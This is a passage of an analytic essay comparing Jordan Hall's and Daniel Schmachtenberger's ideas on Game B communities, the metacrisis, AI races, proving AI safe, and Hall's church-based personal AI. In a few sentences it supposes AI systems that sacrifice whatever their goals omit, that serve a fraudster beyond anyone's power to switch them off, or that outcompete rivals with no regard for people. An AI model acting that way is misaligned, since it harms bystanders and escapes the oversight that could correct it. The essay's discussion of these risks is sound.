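The three men also differed about how much to replace. Hall wanted to rebuild "kind of from scratch", and Schmachtenberger later told Rutt that he couldn't retrofit the current system. Landry, who has written a lot of software, warned that people who start from scratch often lose solutions to problems they have forgotten about. He would replace one component at a time while the whole keeps running. Landry's advice seems better because people still have to eat while the economy is being redesigned, whereas a program can crash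 in testing without hurting anyone.

Others who accept Schmachtenberger's diagnosis go further than Landry and argue that Game B already exists in places. They distinguish tasks that people want to finish, such as a tax return, from practices they want to continue, such as playing music or loving someone well. Modern societies have search engines, contracts, courts and manuals for the tasks, but far less to help people with the practices. On this view, reformers should study the places where the practices already flourish instead of starting from scratch. That would be a much easier way to begin, although it is hard to see how supporting these practices would stop an arms race.

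Hall sorted the work into three time horizons. Over the next two to four years, people had to prevent urgent disasters such as a nuclear war between great powers. The transition would take seven to fifteen years, ending between 2024 and 2032 if counted from 2017, and during it people would prolong the present civilization. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be a stopgap in this period, letting people stop fighting for survival at work. The last horizon was the new civilization, which would need years of design.

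Schmachtenberger wanted people to build prototypes in the meantime, from ecovillages up to whole cities, and to find the smallest size at which they could test a different economy and government. They would copy what worked while improving the existing system. Hall thought the country could make the transition with about 250,000 Americans, each in contact with at least a dozen others, or about 3 million people. He thought they would probably also need a good part of the elite.

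### Hall's town and how fast it could spread

Rutt asked Hall on The Jim Rutt Show how, before everything collapsed, "150 hippies" who had found a better way to live could gain control of the energy that 8 billion people use. Hall said it would take 1,500 to 3,000 people, and that they should be more like "Vulcan Spartans". He described what he called the friendlier of two possible paths. The group would found a complete town that included old people and had its own schools, food and energy. It would sell valuable products to Game A, buy what it couldn't make, and slowly become more self-sufficient. Visitors might live there for a couple of years, absorb the culture, and leave with some of the residents to start another town.

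Hall expected the towns to spread much as early Christianity did, but with less bloodshed, because people would find better friends and more meaning there. The pace would depend on how far newcomers were from being able to take part, how fast the towns could heal them, and how many the towns could absorb without losing coherence. He thought that somewhere between 4 million and 70 million people were already fairly close to being able to take part.

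The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that the number of Christians grew by about 40 per cent a decade, from around 1,000 in the year 40 to nearly 34 million in 350. He chose the rate to connect rough estimates of the starting and final numbers, so it is only a guide. The table shows how long a town of 2,500 would take at that rate and at two faster ones.

| Growth | Years to 3 million people | Years to 8 billion people |
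|---|---|---|
| 40% a decade | about 211 | about 445 |
| 10% a year | about 74 | about 157 |
| Doubling every year | about 10 | about 22 |

Only yearly doubling comes close to Hall's timetable. It would reach his American critical mass in time, but reaching the whole world in fifteen years would require the numbers to grow 2.7-fold every year. Smartphones reached billions of people in about fifteen years, but people didn't need two years of learning before they could own one.

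Two years of preparation would cause serious trouble at that speed. If membership doubled every year, then ignoring births and deaths, three out of four members would have joined within the past two years. Each fully trained member would have three trainees to look after, in a culture that is supposed to depend on people who know it "in their cells". Hall identified this limit but didn't put a number on it. His town would also start with ten to twenty times the Dunbar number of people, so its founders would have to solve the problem of size he raised before recruiting anyone.

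### Would the old world let it happen?

The growth path doesn't really answer Rutt's question about energy. People who stay in Game A go on burning fuel, and may burn more if fuel gets cheaper as others leave. Hall replied that Game B would outcompete the old system because people who collaborate freely and tell the truth invent more. He pointed to Alan Turing and the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who he said had won the Second World War. They showed what invention can do, but they worked for governments, in secret and under military control. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were building, so it is a much better example of Game A's strengths than of Game B's.

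Schmachtenberger gave a more careful version on The Jim Rutt Show, where he acknowledged that warlike cultures had slaughtered peaceful ones. He proposed that a new society protect itself by offering useful inventions to its potential enemies and sharing its methods openly. He thinks nobody could turn those methods into weapons, because anyone who adopted them would lose the incentive to fight. But a group can be honest and generous among its own members and ruthless towards everyone else, as good armies often are, so an enemy could adopt the methods at home and still invade.

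At The Transition, Hall also considered how people might leave the old system. His best case was an economic collapse five to ten times the shock of Trump's election, and he said hyperinflation would be "a godsend" because only imaginary things would disappear. This is badly wrong. When Zimbabwe's currency collapsed in 2008, hospitals closed and a cholera epidemic killed more than 4,000 people. A collapse of the dollar would hit far more people, in a global economy that Hall himself warns is fragile.

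### What people have tried

The earliest attempt was a political party. Rutt told Denizen that he sent Hall a 64-page paper in 2012, and that eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, that September. Within months they launched the Emancipation Party, which proposed ten reforms, including a basic income and a new monetary system. They soon decided that party politics was too narrow and turned to Game B, which had begun as a way to draw people into the party.

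The group then split. Some members thought that better people would create Game B, while others, including Rutt, thought that better institutions would. Hall found the quarrel frustrating, and by 2019 he and Rutt agreed that both were necessary. Rutt now thinks each helps the other, since capable people can build better institutions, and institutions such as good schools produce more capable people.

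The group had at most about a hundred members, fewer than the Dunbar number, and Rutt considered all of them good-hearted, but it still fell apart. Rutt said that they had never even discussed how to govern themselves. The split suggests that good intentions and small numbers aren't enough, but it doesn't refute Hall's account of bands, because the members lived far apart and worked together largely online.

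Rutt has since encouraged people to found "Proto-Bs", experimental communities that would try different rules, such as how equally to share income, and exchange members and lessons. He told Denizen that people needed to start building them, and named none that already existed. Hall was wary of the idea, partly because so many intentional communities care more about how they look than about their foundations. He suggested beginning with better parenting and better behaviour online. No complete town of the kind he described in 2019 appears to have been built.

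Noble Conversations' *The Evolution of Civilization* introduces Hall as the founder of the Civium project. In his essay *From City to Civium*, he argues that the force behind cities, and therefore behind civilization, is breaking down. He starts from scaling laws relating a city's size to what its people produce. In an example by the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues, output grows roughly as population to the power of 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 11 per cent more per person. Hall thinks this advantage came from people meeting face to face. P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on How Ephemeralization through Digitalization Is Creating a Post-Urban Civilization* quotes his thesis that digital communication ends the "cultural logic of the city". People could then live in small places and still work with as many others as they like.

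UnHerd (2020), in an article that otherwise made fun of futurists, found this idea interesting and described it as an alliance between technology and the countryside. Michel Bauwens (2024), in *Construction of the Post-Civilizational Civium Has Begun*, interprets Civium as a world order that people organize across places instead of within them. Remote work has made Hall's thesis more plausible since 2020, at least for people who work at a screen. But the urban share of the world's population has continued to rise.

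## How they came to differ on AI and on the remedy

Hall and Schmachtenberger have said a lot more about AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They still explain the danger in much the same way, as a race that no competitor can safely leave. But Schmachtenberger wants developers to prove that their systems are safe, while Hall, who has since become a Christian, wants each person to own an AI and the church to help people use it well.

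### The metacrisis and the third attractor

Schmachtenberger sees climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI as one problem with common causes, which he and others call the metacrisis. He thinks present societies tend towards one of two bad outcomes. If nobody controls the dangerous technologies, somebody eventually causes a catastrophe. A government strong enough to control them could oppress everyone. He calls these outcomes attractors, the mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into. The "third attractor" is a future that avoids both.

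Present institutions have to be able to develop into that future, so Schmachtenberger looks for methods that people already use on a small scale. One example is Taiwan's digital democracy, in which software helps large groups of citizens find proposals that most of them accept. The approach is well worth trying, but "attractor" is an optimistic word for it, because citizens have to keep defending a democracy, unlike a marble that rolls to the bottom of the bowl by itself. Nobody has shown that a stable third outcome exists.

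Schmachtenberger's own work towards a remedy is mostly research and publishing, through the Consilience Project and the Civilization Research Institute, a think tank he helped to found. On the podcast The Great Simplification in 2024, he discussed a Consilience Project paper on where arguments come from. Its thesis is that ideas usually spread because somebody pays to promote them, and he applied this to the claim that AI will be good for the climate. A longer work, *Development in Progress*, argues against the belief that life keeps getting better. Its claim that people live longer without living better is at best half right, since the number of years a person can expect to live in good health rose by about five worldwide between 2000 and 2019.

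Supporters of the framework argue that it deserves more attention in AI governance, the field that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Researchers there already study races between developers and the ways one risk makes another worse. Schmachtenberger mainly adds an equal fear of oppressive control. Someone who worries only about the race may welcome a world authority that can inspect every data centre, but Schmachtenberger would also ask, reasonably, who restrains that authority. He seldom proposes detailed policy, though, so a regulator who agreed with him still wouldn't know what to require of a developer.

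### AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger argued in 2023 that AI adds risks of its own and speeds up every race already under way, because it helps people achieve almost any goal. His clearest example is oil. Sensors and AI can find pipeline leaks, which is good for the climate, but AI can also interpret seismic records and make new oil cheaper to find. He said in 2024 that 92 per cent of oil companies had major contracts with AI companies.

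People can't protect themselves from a technology simply by refusing to use it. On The Great Simplification in 2023, Schmachtenberger imagined a people who revered the buffalo and therefore wouldn't whip an ox to pull a plough. Their neighbours, who used the plough, grew more food, had more children and survived more bad years. ChatGPT spread much faster than the plough, and other companies soon built products that depended on models like it, which made such models hard to withdraw.

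This is probably his best argument about AI, because it works even if AI never becomes smarter than people. But AI also speeds up repair, as when Linux maintainers fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. He needs to show that harm grows faster than repair, and whether it does may well differ between computer security and oil.

Schmachtenberger also thinks the people building AI have talked themselves into it. Some of OpenAI's staff repeated its history. They left because they thought it was moving too fast, then founded a rival, Anthropic, took $300 million from Google and joined the race. Each new competitor reasons that nobody can stop AI and that whoever gets there first may control everything, so it had better be them. He called this the most extreme case of motivated reasoning he had ever seen.

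He may be right about the motive, but people can have selfish reasons for believing something true. In 2019 he had told Rutt that nobody could stop exponential technology. If so, the developers' first premise is correct, and he has to explain why their conclusion doesn't follow.

### Choosing a goal and proving safety

Schmachtenberger doesn't think developers can solve the problem by giving AI a better goal. He said on The Great Simplification that people have become very good at achieving goals without becoming good at choosing them. For example, an agency that fights world hunger may be funded according to how many people it feeds, which gives it a reason to promote fertilisers that kill sea life, even if nobody there means any harm. It could add sea life to its targets, but they would always leave something out. He concludes that no finite description of the good can serve as an AI's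 goal, because a powerful enough system will sacrifice whatever the description leaves out.

That is a sound warning about a machine that maximises a score without limit. But developers can tell a system to do one limited task, ask when it is unsure, and stop when someone tells it to. Those instructions are finite and don't have to describe everything good. Making a powerful system follow them reliably is hard, but his argument doesn't show that it is impossible.

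In 2024 he proposed that, in the meantime, the makers of anything with a non-trivial chance of causing irreversible catastrophe should have to prove that it is safe. His example was leaded petrol, which American regulators restricted only after the population had lost a total of a billion IQ points to it (a published estimate is 824 million). He thinks AI is so powerful and spreads so fast that people may not get the chance to correct a mistake.

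Proving that a model is safe is hard. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a model causes a disaster in fewer than one use in a million. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no disaster in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Testers would therefore need about three million uses without a disaster, and those uses would have to resemble what the public, including criminals, will do with the model. Even that standard would be too weak for a popular product, because at a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million would mean a thousand disasters a day.

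METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If developers can't tell how capable a model is, they can't show that it is too weak to do serious harm. That difficulty makes Schmachtenberger's caution more reasonable, but it also makes his standard harder to meet. Since he also believes that nobody can foresee all the effects of a new technology, his rule, taken literally, amounts to a ban on powerful AI.

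Schmachtenberger objected to Rutt's carbon tax on the grounds that nobody can force a nuclear power to comply. That objection applies equally to his own rule, because a ban also needs someone to enforce it. It would be easier to defend a rule requiring developers to give good evidence about particular harms, as drug companies do. Such a rule would still be worth having if only some countries adopted it at first.

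### Hall's route to the church

Hall changed his mind about the remedy after trying to build it. He moved from place to place with his wife and daughter, living with different groups and looking for somewhere to start the kind of community his Civium project describes. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 223 Jordan Hall on Cities, Civiums, and Becoming Christian* (2024), he explained why he had given up.

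One reason was that most people can't live by a new value just because they have chosen it. Hall once decided to be a vegetarian and remained one for 20 years, and he had wrongly assumed others were like him. Another reason was the time needed. He said the Puritans in America took about six generations to work out a way of life they could copy from town to town. He now compares the task to watering a wilted plant instead of breeding a new one, which brings him close to Landry's old warning about starting from scratch.

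Rutt gave a good example of what a community can do that a family can't. Parents who refuse to give a nine-year-old a smartphone may cut her off from her friends, who all have one. If the whole community agrees that nobody under 16 gets a smartphone, the refusal doesn't isolate her. This is a small multipolar trap, and a shared rule gets everyone out of it. Hall said on The Jim Rutt Show that religion is the name for institutions that make such rules easy to keep.

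Hall had been working with the psychologist Vervaeke for about two years to find out which parts of religion communities need and which parts corrupt them, so that people could have only the good parts. Hall came to think that a religion needs practices that bind people together, a ranking of what matters most, and rituals that help them live by it. He also concluded that nobody could design all this in the time available.

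Then Hall's wife was invited to a church in the small North Carolina town where they had settled. He was struck by how healthy and happy the families looked, especially the teenagers. He thought it would be wrong to enjoy the community while privately explaining away its beliefs, so he spent about six months reading theology and was later baptised. The church had grown to around 150 people, the Dunbar number, and he was already wondering how it could grow further without losing what made it good.

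Rutt, an agnostic, accepted that Hall was sincere but suspected he was deluded. Hall said he had proved to himself that the Trinity, one God in three persons, is necessary for any possible reality. He didn't give Rutt the proof, so it can't be assessed. Rutt also thought the church's aim of bringing government and industry under Christian principles sounded like theocracy. He would rather let neighbouring communities live by opposite rules, even on abortion, as long as they share a few core values. Hall replied that the good is real and the same for everyone, but that tyranny can't bring anyone to it.

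His experience is decent evidence that a church can sustain the kind of community he had failed to build, but much weaker evidence for its doctrine. He later told Rutt that the ancient Athenians were also a real community, united by their worship of Athena.

### The commons and the personal AI

In February 2025 Hall applied all this to AI in *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show. He argued that the market and the state are not the only options for governing AI. The older alternative is the commons, which is what a community holds and cares for together. He thinks the word is a remnant, since people began to speak of common land only when most land was becoming private. He equates the commons with the church, by which he means any group whose shared practices give it a soul, in his own case the Christian church.

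Hall thinks an AI can be aligned only with something that has a soul. In his view, individuals and true communities have souls but humanity as a whole doesn't, so aligning AI with humanity is impossible. Rutt objected that Aristotle understood the soul as the principle that organises a living thing, and that a society might have one in that sense. Hall answered that a society held together only by procedures has lost its soul. This answer makes his conclusion true by definition. Engineers who talk about alignment usually mean getting a system to do what its developers or users intend, which they can work on without settling whether humanity has a soul.

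Hall's alternative is an "intimate AI" that would run on hardware in its owner's home and recognise its owner by physical features. He thought this was becoming affordable because others can copy an expensive advance for perhaps a thousandth of the original cost, and friends of his ran the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on their own large computer. The AI would learn from intimate information that no company has. He therefore expects it to be more useful than a company's model, so people would buy it for ordinary selfish reasons and the big developers would lose income.

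It would also protect its owner by receiving every call and message first and stopping the frauds. Finally, it would coach its owner, since it can't serve their values until they know what those values are and live by them. Fellow church members would help by pointing out when the owner falls short. Rutt liked the plan but put more weight on connecting the AIs, so that people who trust one another could filter information together. Hall agreed, as long as each AI first had an ethical owner.

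The filter is the most convincing part of Hall's plan, because an AI that has read someone's letters will be better at judging which messages matter to that person. But Hall also thinks it would write better software, which depends much more on general training, where large developers have the advantage. A worse problem is that some owners won't want to be ethical. An AI perfectly aligned with a fraudster would help with fraud, and since it runs at home, nobody else could switch it off.

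### What about developers who don't join?

Rutt asked whether any of this could happen before a few companies, or a single superhuman AI, took control. Hall said it could, because ideas spread quickly online and a first product could be ready within 12 months. Whether it would happen, he said, was a "spiritual question" that depended on whether people choose what is good or act from fear and the desire for power.

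Hall relies on customers to leave developers that carry on as before and on the laboratories' staff to quit, since nothing in the plan binds those developers. He thinks the people who joined OpenAI early because they wanted to build something good have been betrayed, and that the power lies in their abilities rather than the company's capital. Rutt agreed that if the best researchers all stopped working for the "oligarchs", that could be enough.

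Schmachtenberger's history of the AI laboratories suggests that it isn't enough for conscientious people to leave. Some left OpenAI, and the result was another competitor. Leaving also doesn't change the incentives of those who stay, so Hall's plan works only if nearly everyone leaves or somebody penalises those who remain.

### The Divine Economy

Hall's 2026 essay *The Great Transition* turns the idea into a plan, which he calls the Divine Economy, for small businesses. He argues that big companies won in the 20th century because they could afford specialists, were easier for investors to evaluate, and could spread an improvement through the whole firm. AI can now do the specialists' work cheaply and help investors compare hundreds of local businesses. If the software is open source, an improvement by one business can reach all the others.

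In his example, a 25-year-old church member starts a window-washing business. After 18 months, its records show steady growth and loyal customers. An investor's AI finds the records, the church vouches for the owner, and the investor puts in $10,000. Hall wants churches to run the network because their members already trust one another, whereas a company would start charging rent as soon as people depended on it. That trust is real, but members would depend on a church-run network too, and someone who lost their faith could also lose their customers and investor.

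In *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*, a discussion on the Second Renaissance forum, one reader objected that Hall's plan serves enterprising, religious people and leaves everyone else in an economy he describes as dying. The reader added that cheap AI could equally help worker cooperatives or town-owned businesses. Another reader replied that every group has insiders and outsiders, and that Hall has no duty to argue for other people's plans. That is a fair defense of a church project, but Hall offers his as the way through a transition that affects everybody.

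On 3 March 2026 he appeared on Deep Talks' *The AI Apocalypse is Here*, an "emergency" episode about AI that carries out tasks by itself. But later that year, in No Way Out's *The Transcendent OODA Loop*, he said he had gone from relatively pessimistic about AI to "meaningfully optimistic". He believes that one strategy is best in every situation, that any AI that doesn't adopt it will lose to one that does, and that the winning kind "looks pretty good for us humans." He still worries about abundance. Many people became obese when food became plentiful, and he thinks people will need much more discipline once AI makes other things plentiful.

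This optimism is hard to reconcile with his and Schmachtenberger's earlier argument that competition rewards whoever wins, however much harm they do. An AI could have an excellent strategy for beating other AIs and still have no use for people.

### Where the two now differ

Neither man presents these differences as a quarrel with the other. Hall describes a change from his own earlier views, and in 2025 he still spoke approvingly of his work with Schmachtenberger and Landry. The differences between the two men are inferred from separate interviews. Schmachtenberger appears to have made no statement in 2025 or 2026 as detailed as those he made in 2023 and 2024, so he may have changed his mind too.

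They still agree most about what makes AI dangerous. Hall told Rutt that the three of them had distinguished catastrophes from existential threats, and he counted AI as an existential threat because its output helps make better AI. But Hall now worries at least as much about a world in which people survive but lose their communities. His example is a café where the owner knows everyone being replaced by a Starbucks where nobody talks. Schmachtenberger talks more about physical destruction, including the destruction of other species.

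Both men reject aligning AI to a single formula for what humanity wants. Hall would have each AI serve one person. Schmachtenberger's concern for future generations and other forms of life suggests that this wouldn't satisfy him, since a person's AI could serve that person well at everyone else's expense. Hall's plan would also put powerful AI in millions of homes, beyond anyone's control, which is close to the danger both men described when they warned that ever smaller groups were gaining catastrophic power.

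Hall and Schmachtenberger both see something religious in the AI laboratories. Schmachtenberger said in 2024 that many people there hope to upload their minds and live forever, much as believers hope to become angels. He compared the hope that AI will solve everything to the hope that Jesus or friendly aliens will save the world, and called it a child's wish for a parent. He was not referring to Hall. Hall thinks that everyone worships something and that AI will have a priesthood whatever happens, so people should try to get good priests. He doesn't say how they would remove bad ones, which is the main purpose of elections and courts.

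They differ most clearly on public institutions. Schmachtenberger's rule needs a regulator that can say no. According to the critical reader on the Second Renaissance forum, another of Hall's 2026 essays proposes that churches use religious-freedom law to give their members experimental treatments outside medical regulation. Someone could consistently support both, because a risky treatment mainly endangers the patient who chose it, while a dangerous AI endangers people who did not consent to the risk.
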